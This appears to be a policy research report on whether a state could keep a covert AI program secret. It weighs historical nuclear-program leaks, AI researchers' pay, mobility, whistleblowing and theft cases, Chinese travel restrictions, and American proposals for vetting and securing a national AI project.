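Israel began building its nuclear complex at Dimona in about 1958. The United States identified the reactor in 1960, and Israel's prime minister then told parliament that it was for peaceful research. By the mid-1970s American intelligence believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, which Israel has never admitted.

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona, lost his job in 1985 and left Israel with about 60 photographs he had secretly taken at the site. The Sunday Times in London published his account in October 1986. It suggested that Israel had 100 to 200 weapons, several times as many as most outsiders had thought. Israeli agents had already lured him to Rome and taken him back to Israel, where a court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

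According to the newspaper, Dimona had about 2,700 employees, of whom about 150 worked in the underground plant that separated plutonium for the weapons. Vanunu was one of the 150. Like the machinist and the technician who spied at Los Alamos, he was not senior but had access to secret work.

For Dimona, the formula's result depends heavily on whom we count and which leak rate we use. If the number of people and the leak rate stayed constant for the 28 years from 1958 to 1986, the chance of exposure is about 2% with 150 people and the low rate. With 2,700 people and the high rate, it is almost 100%. Any outcome would fit a range that wide, so Dimona doesn't test the formula.

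Taiwan started working toward a bomb in the late 1960s, after China tested one. The United States became suspicious and in the late 1970s made Taiwan give up the most sensitive work. Taiwan later resumed some of it in secret, but by the early 1980s Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear energy research institute, was passing information to the CIA. In January 1988 the CIA helped him and his family leave for the United States. The US government then forced Taiwan to end the program and close its research reactor.

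Chang was first an insider spy and then a defector. He had studied in the United States, and he later said he thought giving up the bomb was in the interest of Taiwan's people. Unlike Vanunu, who went to a newspaper, Chang told one government, which had the power to stop the program. The number of people who worked on the Taiwanese bomb is unclear, so this case is weak evidence about group size. But a smaller staff would not have prevented the leak unless it had excluded Chang, who was the deputy director.

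| Program | Staff | First detected abroad | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | About 100 to 300 at the weapons plant | 1977, after about 3 years, by Soviet intelligence, which told the United States | 1993, after 19 years, by the president, to parliament, the UN and the IAEA |
| Israel | About 2,700 at Dimona, about 150 of them in the underground plant | 1960, after about 2 years, by the United States | 1986, after about 28 years, by a technician, to a newspaper |
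| Taiwan | Unknown | 1970s, by the United States | 1988, after about 20 years, by the institute's deputy director, who had been telling the CIA for several years |

The smaller programs did not consistently keep their secrets longer. Dimona had at least nine times as many people as Circle, yet its inner workings stayed out of the newspapers longer than South Africa's program did. The Soviet biological weapons program, which was larger still, had no known defector for 17 years after the 1972 ban, while Chang revealed a far smaller program that was still running.

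These examples disprove the claims that a large program must leak quickly and that a small one is safe. But we can't use them to estimate how much secrecy a state gains by halving a program's staff, because the programs also differed in how freely their people could travel, how harshly the state punished leakers and how badly other governments wanted to know. There are too few cases to separate the effect of size from the effects of these other differences.

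Foreign governments also noticed all three nuclear programs before the best-known disclosures. A desert test site and a large reactor are hard to hide, and in South Africa and Israel these physical signs did more than leaks to reveal that something was going on. An AI program in an existing data center would have fewer such signs, so its secrecy would depend more on its people.

### Programs that nobody discovered

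Every case in this section is a secret that came out, which probably makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. If 100 programs of the same size each had a 5% chance of exposure within six years, five would be exposed on average. Someone who studied only those five, and assumed as Grimes did that each had at least an even chance of exposure, would estimate a leak rate about 14 times too high.

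He accepts that this bias may exist but expects his inflated headcounts to outweigh it. They might, since the two errors push in opposite directions, but checking would require counting the secrets that have survived, which nobody can do.

The missing cases may also distort the comparison between large and small groups. Even if nobody talks, a large program's buildings and purchases can reveal it, so it has a fair chance of entering the historical record, while a small program may leave no record at all. The small programs we know about would then be mostly the ones that somebody betrayed, which would make small groups look leakier than they are. This is a reason not to read too much into Vanunu and Chang.

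South Africa tried to erase the evidence of its program. After melting down the weapons, staff at Circle removed walls and dug out the concrete floor of the main uranium section. By the time de Klerk made his announcement, officials had shredded most of the classified documents. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that they wanted to be able to deny the program had ever existed, and that several expected it to stay secret forever. But they still had hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, which they had to declare to inspectors. A state that deleted a secret AI model would be left with chips that looked like anyone else's. Inspectors would learn little from the chips unless the state also had to account for their use.

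## Do high pay and easy movement make AI researchers leak more or less?

High pay and easy movement probably make AI researchers less likely to expose a program deliberately, since someone who dislikes the work can leave for another good job. But researchers who leave take what they know with them, so a mobile workforce may spread knowledge of how a program's model works even while keeping quiet about the program's existence.

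An insider who knows a secret can reveal it to the public or an authority, take it to a new employer, steal it for money or for a state, or stay silent. Pay, stock and outside job offers make some of these outcomes more likely and others less likely. AI companies have recently had cases of all four.

### What AI researchers earn

*Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent that amount on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026. That is $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. The figure is the company's cost rather than take-home pay, so it presumably includes stock and benefits as well as salaries, and it averages researchers with salespeople and lawyers. It may be slightly too low, because it matches the quarter's total divided by the 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September. The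 company was growing fast, so it probably had fewer employees for most of the quarter.

The most sought-after researchers earn far more. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi 2026) reports that competition between companies in 2025 pushed some of their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Even that does not guarantee that they stay. According to Kabir, one researcher left Meta after a year, despite being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

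Much of this pay normally comes as stock that *vests*, meaning employees receive it in stages for as long as they stay. Suppose an engineer's $4 million grant vests evenly over four years. After one year, she owns $1 million of stock and would lose the other $3 million if the company fired her, so she has a strong reason to keep quiet. After three years, she would lose only $1 million, and she owns $3 million that could support her if she chose to speak freely.

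A company can keep giving employees unvested stock to lose by granting more every year. But Curi lists favorable vesting schedules among the perks of top researchers, so the people who know the most may have the least unvested stock at risk. A company also loses some leverage once employees can sell their stock. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock to investors, and Anthropic's planned stock market listing would make it easier for its staff to sell.

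### How often they move

Senior people regularly move between rival AI companies. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes several who joined Anthropic in the first half of that year. Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, came to work on computing infrastructure. Eric Boyd came from Microsoft, where he had overseen the systems that ran both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined to build a new pre-training team, although he had spent years elsewhere in between.

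Changing employers is legally easy for many AI researchers because many of the leading American developers are in California, where courts generally do not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), from the venture capital firm SignalFire, found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Those figures imply that about 11% to 18% of recruits left each year. Hanford's construction crews lost a larger share than that in an average month, but a pipefitter who quit took away far less knowledge than a departing AI researcher does.

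Movement between countries is slower. The Paulson Institute's research group MacroPolo looked at researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022 (*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, 2024). Among the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Many had therefore moved from China to the United States, and most of those seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were (*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025).

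An American program that hired the best people available would employ many with family and former classmates in China, while a Chinese program could hire mostly people who had never lived abroad. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) found that more than half of about 200 DeepSeek researchers had never left China to study or work. Such people have fewer foreign friends to confide in and fewer foreign employers who know their work.

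### Speaking out

Money can make a potential whistleblower more or less likely to leak. She could lose her unvested stock, and any stock she keeps may fall in value if her disclosure hurts the company. But savings let her live without a salary, and outside offers reduce the damage from being fired. A fired AI researcher can also have much better prospects than most people who leak from a government laboratory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024 over an alleged leak, was running an investment fund with more than $1.5 billion a year or so later.

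Several AI employees have openly criticized their companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed the criticism, according to Curi. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken," according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

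Both resignations are closer to whistleblowing than to any of the other outcomes, since Coxon and Robinson told the public about what they saw as serious failings. But a person can condemn a company's culture without revealing anything confidential. Both also left before or as they spoke, so they no longer had to worry about keeping their jobs.

Participants in the largest protest each gave up much less. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A company can't easily punish hundreds of employees who are hard to replace for petitioning the government. The letter was public dissent, and signing it didn't require revealing any secrets. Most of the signers' colleagues did not sign. By September, Anthropic alone had nearly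 five times as many employees as the letter had signatures.

Researchers who are hard to replace can also change a company's decisions by arguing about them, which gives them less reason to leak. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers had criticized it openly, Curi reports. Employees also say they helped push the company toward accepting regulation.

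Management does not always listen, though. By the end of 2022, some OpenAI employees had warned its leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of its technology too easily, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The company says that it invests heavily in security, and in August 2026 it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Five people familiar with the warnings eventually described them to reporters anonymously. Anonymity protects a leaker's stock and career better than any outside job offer, as long as the company does not find out who talked.

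#### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026), *The Wall Street Journal* reported that all three worked on safety and had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, and that its safety teams see internal information that requires a high degree of trust.

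OpenAI did not name the researchers or the organization, or indicate what the material was. Without the researchers' own account, it is hard to know whether they were whistleblowers. From OpenAI's description, they may have been passing on evidence of danger that the company had ignored, or asking friends in the field for advice on a technical problem.

In 2024, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over what it called leaks. According to Riley, Aschenbrenner later said he lost his job after sharing a safety document with outside researchers. He has also said he annoyed management by warning the board about weak security, but OpenAI has denied that this was why it fired him.

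Many AI researchers trained in academia, where sharing drafts with outsiders is normal. In a covert program, this habit could be more dangerous than anger at the employer, because someone who does not think of sharing a draft as leaking will not weigh the risks first.

### Taking knowledge to a new employer

High pay encourages researchers to take what they know to a rival company, because the rival is paying partly for what they learned in their last job. Unvested stock gives them a reason to stay, but a rival that wants someone badly enough can replace it.

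Confidentiality agreements protect documents better than know-how. A researcher who changes employers can leave every file behind and follow the agreement as closely as anyone could, but she will still remember which approaches failed. If she looks doubtful when someone suggests testing one of them, her new team can skip a month of useless tests.

Nordeen and Boyd are both examples of this outcome, which is not improper. They took years of experience building large computing systems to a competitor that hired them for it.

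The boundary with theft is not always clear. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving, shortly after selling about $7 million of xAI stock. If the allegations are right, receiving millions of dollars did not stop him from copying the files, and selling the stock had left him with less reason to protect the company's value.

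What departing employees know also depends on what their employer let them see. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, and anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and messiness once gave it some protection, but AI agents can now search through that much material. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls, and that the repository does not contain its models' weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves.

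When a researcher leaves a covert program for a new employer, the knowledge she takes with her mainly threatens the secrecy of the program's methods, but it can also make people suspect that the program exists. Even if she stayed in the same country and never mentioned where she had worked, her new colleagues could notice that a well-known specialist had published nothing for two years and seemed to know the answer to an unpublished problem. If she moved abroad, her knowledge would reach people whose government might be very interested in how she got it.

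### Stealing for money or for a state

Good pay is most likely to stop people who would spy because they need money. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was in debt when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. Moscow paid him roughly $2.5 million over nine years. Anthropic spends about that much on an average employee in two years, or in about five after adjusting Ames's payments for inflation. A foreign intelligence service could afford to match Anthropic's spending, but it would have to offer a great deal of money to change an AI researcher's life.

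Many spies have had motives other than money. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) examined 173 Americans who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2007. Before 1990, the leading motive was money. Afterward it was divided loyalties, meaning an attachment to another country or cause, and about 80% of the spies received no payment. Some of the unpaid spies may have wanted money but been caught by the FBI before they received it. But high pay would not have changed the minds of those who acted from belief, as most of the 1940s atomic spies did.

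In a study called Project Slammer, American intelligence agencies interviewed imprisoned spies about why they had spied. An interim report from 1990 describes people who had seen themselves as special and deserving, were dissatisfied with their situation and believed they had no easier way out than espionage. An AI researcher with three job offers can change jobs instead, which suggests that mobility may protect against espionage at least as well as pay does.

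Neither study can show how much high pay protects against leaks. Both cover people who got caught, many of them in modestly paid military or government jobs. Measuring the effect of pay would require comparing spies with colleagues who had similar access but different pay, and hardly any known spy has earned what AI researchers earn now.

#### Linwei Ding

The clearest case of theft by an AI company's employee is that of Linwei Ding, a former software engineer at Google. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that connects thousands of them into one supercomputer.

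During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then set up his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored program in Shanghai that recruits talented people to work in China.

A prosecutor told the jury that Ding "wanted more from his career than his own knowledge or skill could provide" (Poritz, 2026, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*). If that is right, a higher salary at Google might not have helped, because Ding wanted to run a company.

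The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that he meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The evidence that he stole for a state is weak, so the case belongs under theft for money or advancement.

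The theft was not sophisticated. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that it was described as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." Yet Google cut off his access only after it learned about his pitch to investors. His lawyers argued that many of the 105 documents in the case were not really secret because more than 160,000 Google employees could open them, according to Poritz (2026), in *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. Such broad access also makes the size of a design team a poor guide to how many people can steal its work, since a company may credit a few hundred people for a model and let a hundred times as many read about the machines that trained it.

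Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). That was light compared with the maximum of ten years for each trade secrets count. He is appealing his conviction, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

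#### The recording device at OpenAI

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings in the room often covered unreleased research and the company's dealings with governments, and he was not authorized to attend them.

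Prosecutors describe extensive ties between Alfozan and Saudi Arabia. He was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture there, according to AsiaOne. He had used an internal AI tool to look up which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors allege a Saudi military official bought the tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the country in October. Agents arrested Alfozan days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

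These are allegations. The charge concerns the recorder and does not accuse him of working for the Saudi state. His lawyer says he came to the United States "with a dream" (Combs 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*). Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a judge ordered him to stay in custody after prosecutors argued that he has considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia.

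If the allegations are true, the case counts as theft, probably with a state's involvement. It also shows how the AI job market could help a foreign government. New ventures approach AI engineers all the time, so talking to a recruiter from abroad does not look suspicious. A government can start with a genuine job offer and ask for secrets later.

Alfozan worked on products, so his official role was not close to the most sensitive research. The recorder would have been a way around that. OpenAI believes someone installed it on about September 28, which would mean it was in place for only about two days.

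In both cases the attraction seems to have been a bigger role in a new venture abroad. A foreign state can offer that for less money than it would need to outbid Anthropic's payroll. But these are only two cases, one of them unproven, among the tens of thousands of people who work at AI companies, and they give no reason to treat foreign-born researchers as likely thieves. According to MacroPolo, 38% of top researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China and 37% had one from the United States, so any rule that excluded people with foreign ties would exclude a large part of the field while catching almost no thieves.

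### Saying nothing

Most people who leave AI companies say nothing in public. At the departure rate SignalFire found for OpenAI, a company of 4,000 would lose about 700 people a year. Only a small number of former OpenAI employees have publicly criticized it.

For some years, OpenAI used its employees' stock to keep them quiet. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, revealed that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it or even mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose stock that had already vested. This threat was much stronger than the usual one because people could lose savings they thought they already owned.

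Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded AI Futures Project, refused to sign. According to *The New York Times*, his stock was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth. After Piper's article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested stock. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

Few people had spoken about the agreement before then, which suggests that it worked on most of those who signed. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that it doesn't work on everyone. The threat of losing a fortune deters people who are mildly unhappy, but people who believe that a company is endangering the world may be willing to give up the money, and they are also the most likely to expose a covert program.

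Being able to quit easily can keep researchers quiet even when nobody threatens them. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with an organization can leave or complain, and that an easy exit tends to reduce complaints because those who care most are often the first to go. An AI researcher who dislikes a project can take a job elsewhere next month at similar pay. She may feel that leaving has dealt with the problem, and causing a scandal would reduce the value of her stock in her old company.

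Hirschman also thought that complaints could be more effective when people can leave, since managers listen to people they need to keep. That fits OpenAI's experience with its researchers. Whether researchers leave or complain successfully, fewer grievances should end in leaks.

### Would people in a secret program behave the same way?

The table sorts the cases and asks what the same act would do to a program whose existence was secret.

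| Case | Outcome | Would it expose a covert program? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements (until May 2024) | Silence | No |
| Nordeen and Boyd join Anthropic (2026) | Knowledge carried to a new employer | Only if their new colleagues guessed where it came from |
| Ding copies Google's files (2022–2023) | Theft, for his own business | Perhaps to whoever received the files |
| Recording device at OpenAI (September 2026) | Theft, possibly for a state (alleged) | To one foreign government at most, unless it told others |
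| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Public dissent | Yes, but nobody could safely circulate it |
| Coxon and Robinson resign (September and October 2026) | Closest to public whistleblowing | Yes, if they described the program |
| OpenAI dismisses three researchers (October 2026) | Whistleblowing or an ordinary leak, depending on what they shared and why | Yes, if the outside group understood what it had received |

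Speaking out in public would do the most damage to a covert program, yet it was safest at a lawful company. Coxon and Robinson gave up jobs they could probably replace. Someone who publicly described a secret state program might go to prison, and wouldn't have 1,100 colleagues signing the same page. AI companies also have what Curi describes as largely freewheeling policies that let researchers share their opinions about the AI race online. A covert program would forbid this and try to recruit people who had never wanted to do it. The number of open critics at AI companies therefore probably overstates how many people in a secret program would speak out.

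On the other hand, the wrongdoing would be much clearer in a program that broke an international agreement. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic argue about how much risk is acceptable, and managers there can disagree with them. An employee of a program that broke an agreement would know that the state was lying to other countries about something they might consider a threat to their survival. Some people who would never resign over a safety policy might disclose that. We have no good way to tell whether this would outweigh the fear of prison.

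The company cases allow only a very rough estimate of how often people in a secret AI program would leak. OpenAI has dismissed five people over alleged leaks, two in April 2024 and three in October 2026. If it averaged 4,000 employees over those two and a half years, that is one case for every 2,000 person-years, about twice the highest leak rate that Grimes estimated. At that rate, his formula gives a group of 500 people about an even chance of exposure within three years. But the five cases are leaks to outsiders, and none revealed a program that nobody knew about. OpenAI also did not catch every leak, and most of its staff had no access to its most sensitive work. The true rate for a secret program could easily be ten times higher or lower.

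A state would also struggle to reproduce the conditions that keep well-paid researchers quiet. Matching Anthropic's average cost per person for 500 people would take about $640 million a year, which is hard to hide. The state could not offer stock that anyone could sell, because the program would officially not exist. The nearest substitute is probably a large bonus paid years later if the secret has held. Like unvested stock, it would do little to stop someone who cared more about revealing the secret than about the money.

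A covert program would find it harder to reproduce the freedom to quit. An unhappy researcher at a company can continue her career at a rival. If a covert program allowed such moves, people who understood its methods would join the rest of the industry every year. If it did not, its unhappiest employees would have to stay, learning more each month and with fewer harmless ways to stop taking part. That would remove the easier way out that the spies in Project Slammer thought they lacked.

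## Could a state keep its AI researchers quiet?

A state could probably keep AI researchers quieter than a company can, especially if it controls who leaves the country. A company can fire and sue an employee it catches leaking. A state can also vet people before they learn anything, watch them at work, stop them from traveling and send them to prison. But several of these measures would drive away people the program needs. Researchers who suddenly go quiet can also reveal a program without leaking anything.

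### The physicist who noticed a silence

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov was a Red Army lieutenant and a nuclear physicist who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. He wanted the Soviet Union to resume the nuclear research it had suspended in 1941, but he could not persuade his colleagues or the government, according to a review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books. Then he saw in recent foreign journals that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear topics. He concluded that the work had become secret because the Americans were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet program.

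Flyorov was right, but his evidence was weaker than it sounds. Soviet nuclear research had stopped because most of the physicists were doing other war work, and the silence in America could have had the same cause, since many physicists there were working on radar.

The missing papers also couldn't show how far the Americans had got. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how a few physicists tried in spring 1939 to keep research on chain reactions out of print. It took them more than a year to get wider agreement, so papers on the subject began disappearing from journals in 1940, when the American effort was still small.

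It is unclear how much Flyorov's letter mattered by itself. Soviet intelligence confirmed that the West was working on a bomb, and the army recalled him from the front in 1943, according to Scientific Russia. Still, he had correctly inferred a secret project from published journals, and vetting at the American laboratories could not have prevented that.

### Could AI researchers disappear today?

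Flyorov's method is now well known. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, has retold the story under a headline about how journals' silence exposed the American bomb project. AI researchers also leave more traces than physicists did in 1942, including code, conference talks and social media posts. DeepSeek's contributor lists mark the people who have left.

But an AI researcher who stops publishing is less suspicious than a physicist was, because AI companies keep many of their results secret for commercial reasons. Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough to show who builds their models, so it isn't unusual for someone who joins one of them to stop writing papers.

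Suppose a foreign intelligence agency follows 2,000 AI researchers, and in a normal year 200 of them stop publishing AI research because they join a secretive company or change fields. If a covert program hires 50 others, the agency sees 250 stop. The increase might make it suspicious, but four out of five of the 250 would have nothing to do with the program. If a large company also stopped publishing that year, the agency might not notice the 50.

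The most famous researchers would be much harder to hide. Business reporters cover even one well-known researcher's move to Anthropic, so they would probably ask questions if 20 of them left their jobs without saying where they were going.

People who think a secret AI project is impossible often argue that the world would notice top researchers quitting and gathering at a military site. The usual reply is that the Manhattan Project gathered many of the world's most famous physicists without alarming the public. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, by Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), describes scientists with cover stories and families arriving at Los Alamos by train under code names. Even a Cleveland newspaper article about the town attracted little attention.

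That reply is only partly convincing. In 1944 censors were asking editors to avoid the subject, and millions of Americans had gone away to do war work they couldn't discuss. A peacetime program would have neither advantage. Flyorov also noticed the Manhattan Project even though the public didn't. A state secretly breaking an AI agreement has more to fear from one foreign specialist like him than from the general public.

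On the other hand, AI researchers might not have to move. Los Alamos had to gather physicists from universities across the country, while a leading AI company already employs hundreds of the researchers a state would need in one place. If a state worked through such a company, most of them could keep their employer and home address, so outsiders would have fewer disappearances to notice.

### China's limits on travel

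China already restricts travel by some of its AI researchers, which shows the kind of control a state can have over them. The restrictions aren't evidence of a covert program, because these researchers work for companies that operate openly.

For years, China has limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state-owned companies. It has now extended these limits to staff at private AI companies. In 2025 officials advised, but did not order, leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, tighter controls began at DeepSeek in early 2026 and then spread to other companies, and employers have collected some top researchers' passports.

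By May, some people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint, says officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. It is unclear how many people this covers.

In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also need approval, even for short trips. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site that summarized the report, notes that the requirement is not a complete ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family.

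China's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026, English translation from Sinocism) also took effect on September 15. It lets ministries bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Exit bans for several other offenses last between six months and three years, but the regulation sets no time limit for this one. Officials normally have to give the person written reasons, but if that could affect national security, they don't have to tell the person about the ban, so a researcher might learn of it only at the airport.

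The regulation does not require everyone to ask permission to leave, as the lawyers Song and Guan (2026) point out, so the approvals that Bloomberg describes seem to depend on separate, less formal instructions. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that only actual cases would show outsiders how widely China applies the rules (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

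#### What travel limits can and can't prevent

Travel limits mainly make it harder to defect or to meet a foreign intelligence officer in person. They work better when they also cover families, because a researcher who goes abroad alone may not be willing to leave their family behind. But when travel requires approval, the limits depend on officials correctly judging whom to approve. Pasechnik, for example, defected on an approved trip to France.

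Travel limits do much less to stop people from talking. Several people told Bloomberg, an American news organization, about the Chinese restrictions, though they asked for anonymity because the subject was sensitive. They may not have been researchers, but they evidently knew what the government was telling researchers.

The travel limits also affect who stays in China. ThePrint's report warns that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying home and going abroad earlier in their careers. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma, who directs the research center Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. When an engineer leaves at 23, the country loses a possible future star but few secrets. The policy may therefore protect secrecy quite well even if it weakens China's AI industry.

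### American proposals for a secured project

People in the United States have discussed a secured national AI project since at least 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI that matches people at most tasks. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how to staff and protect such a project. Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers and former intelligence officers.

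Harris and Harris found that personnel security at AI companies was poor. As independent researchers, they had received updates on companies' secret training runs as early as 2020. Current and former researchers told them that a single idea could let a rival train a frontier model ten times as efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes.

They want a national project to investigate its staff's relatives and past travel, monitor staff communications, and inspect personal phones and laptops. They acknowledge that this would slow research and frustrate researchers. They rely on many anonymous sources and favor much stronger government involvement, so their claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab deserves some caution. But Scher also considers AI secrets small and hard to protect, so the point about ten-minute conversations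 seems sound.

#### Vetting

The government's usual vetting would work poorly for AI. Tschirhart and Stockton say that a standard background check can take months or even years. Security professionals told Harris and Harris that the process for a Top Secret clearance is too slow and misses a lot. It makes little use of public information online, doesn't check foreign sources in their own languages, and can even miss a criminal record if the person has moved to another county. Harris and Harris propose using private background-check companies instead, and an executive order that would let AI companies hire and dismiss people based on the results.

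Vetting also gives more people a hint that a secret program exists. Investigators may interview an applicant's friends and relatives. If a program needed 500 people and had to vet 750 to get them, with three interviews for each, 2,250 outsiders would learn that an AI researcher they knew was applying for sensitive work. They wouldn't know what the work was, and AI companies' ordinary government contracts could explain the application. The 250 applicants who failed or withdrew would probably know more, and they would go back to their old jobs.

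#### Isolation and monitoring

Researchers may refuse to live in isolation. Harris and Harris want the project's data centers to be far from cities because remote sites are easier to protect. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told Tschirhart and Stockton that top engineers would go to a startup if the alternative was rural North Dakota. People at Los Alamos accepted isolation partly because of the war, and they had no competing offers of stock from startups.

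A state might not have to put most of its AI researchers under the strictest security rules. Sella Nevo, who led a study at the research organization RAND that defined five levels of security for AI models, thinks a national project would need the highest level. But he told Tschirhart and Stockton that the strictest rules would affect only small groups working directly on the most advanced models, since most people at a lab don't need access to a model's full weights. That would make recruitment easier, but many people who knew what the project was for would be outside the strictest controls.

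After Edward Snowden's disclosures, the NSA began monitoring staff for unusual behavior and requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks. Such measures could have stopped Linwei Ding from copying Google's files, but they would do little to stop a researcher from remembering one good idea and mentioning it to a friend.

### The foreign-born researchers

Most leading AI researchers in the United States are probably foreign-born. A senior researcher at one of the top labs told Harris and Harris that the share there was "well over 50%." That is one person's estimate, but it is consistent with MacroPolo's data, in which about 63% of top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree abroad. The foreign-born share could be higher than that, because some of the rest may be immigrants who went to American colleges.

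Tschirhart and Stockton say that nearly 50% of top AI talent originally comes from China, and that it might be impossible to get security clearances for a large fraction of the people a project would want. The 50% figure seems to describe top researchers worldwide. MacroPolo put the share at 38% for those at American institutions.

A project that excluded these people would lose much of its staff. If a team of 500 had the same mix as MacroPolo's researchers, a rule against anyone with a first degree from China would remove 190 of them. A rule against all foreign first degrees would remove 315, leaving 185. The project would have to replace the people it excluded with less experienced Americans or do without them.

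Such rules would also miss many leakers. Of the four known spies at Los Alamos, only Fuchs was born abroad. A ban on foreign-born scientists would have kept him out, along with Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, and Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical work.

Excluding a researcher can send their knowledge abroad. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. American officials kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile program.

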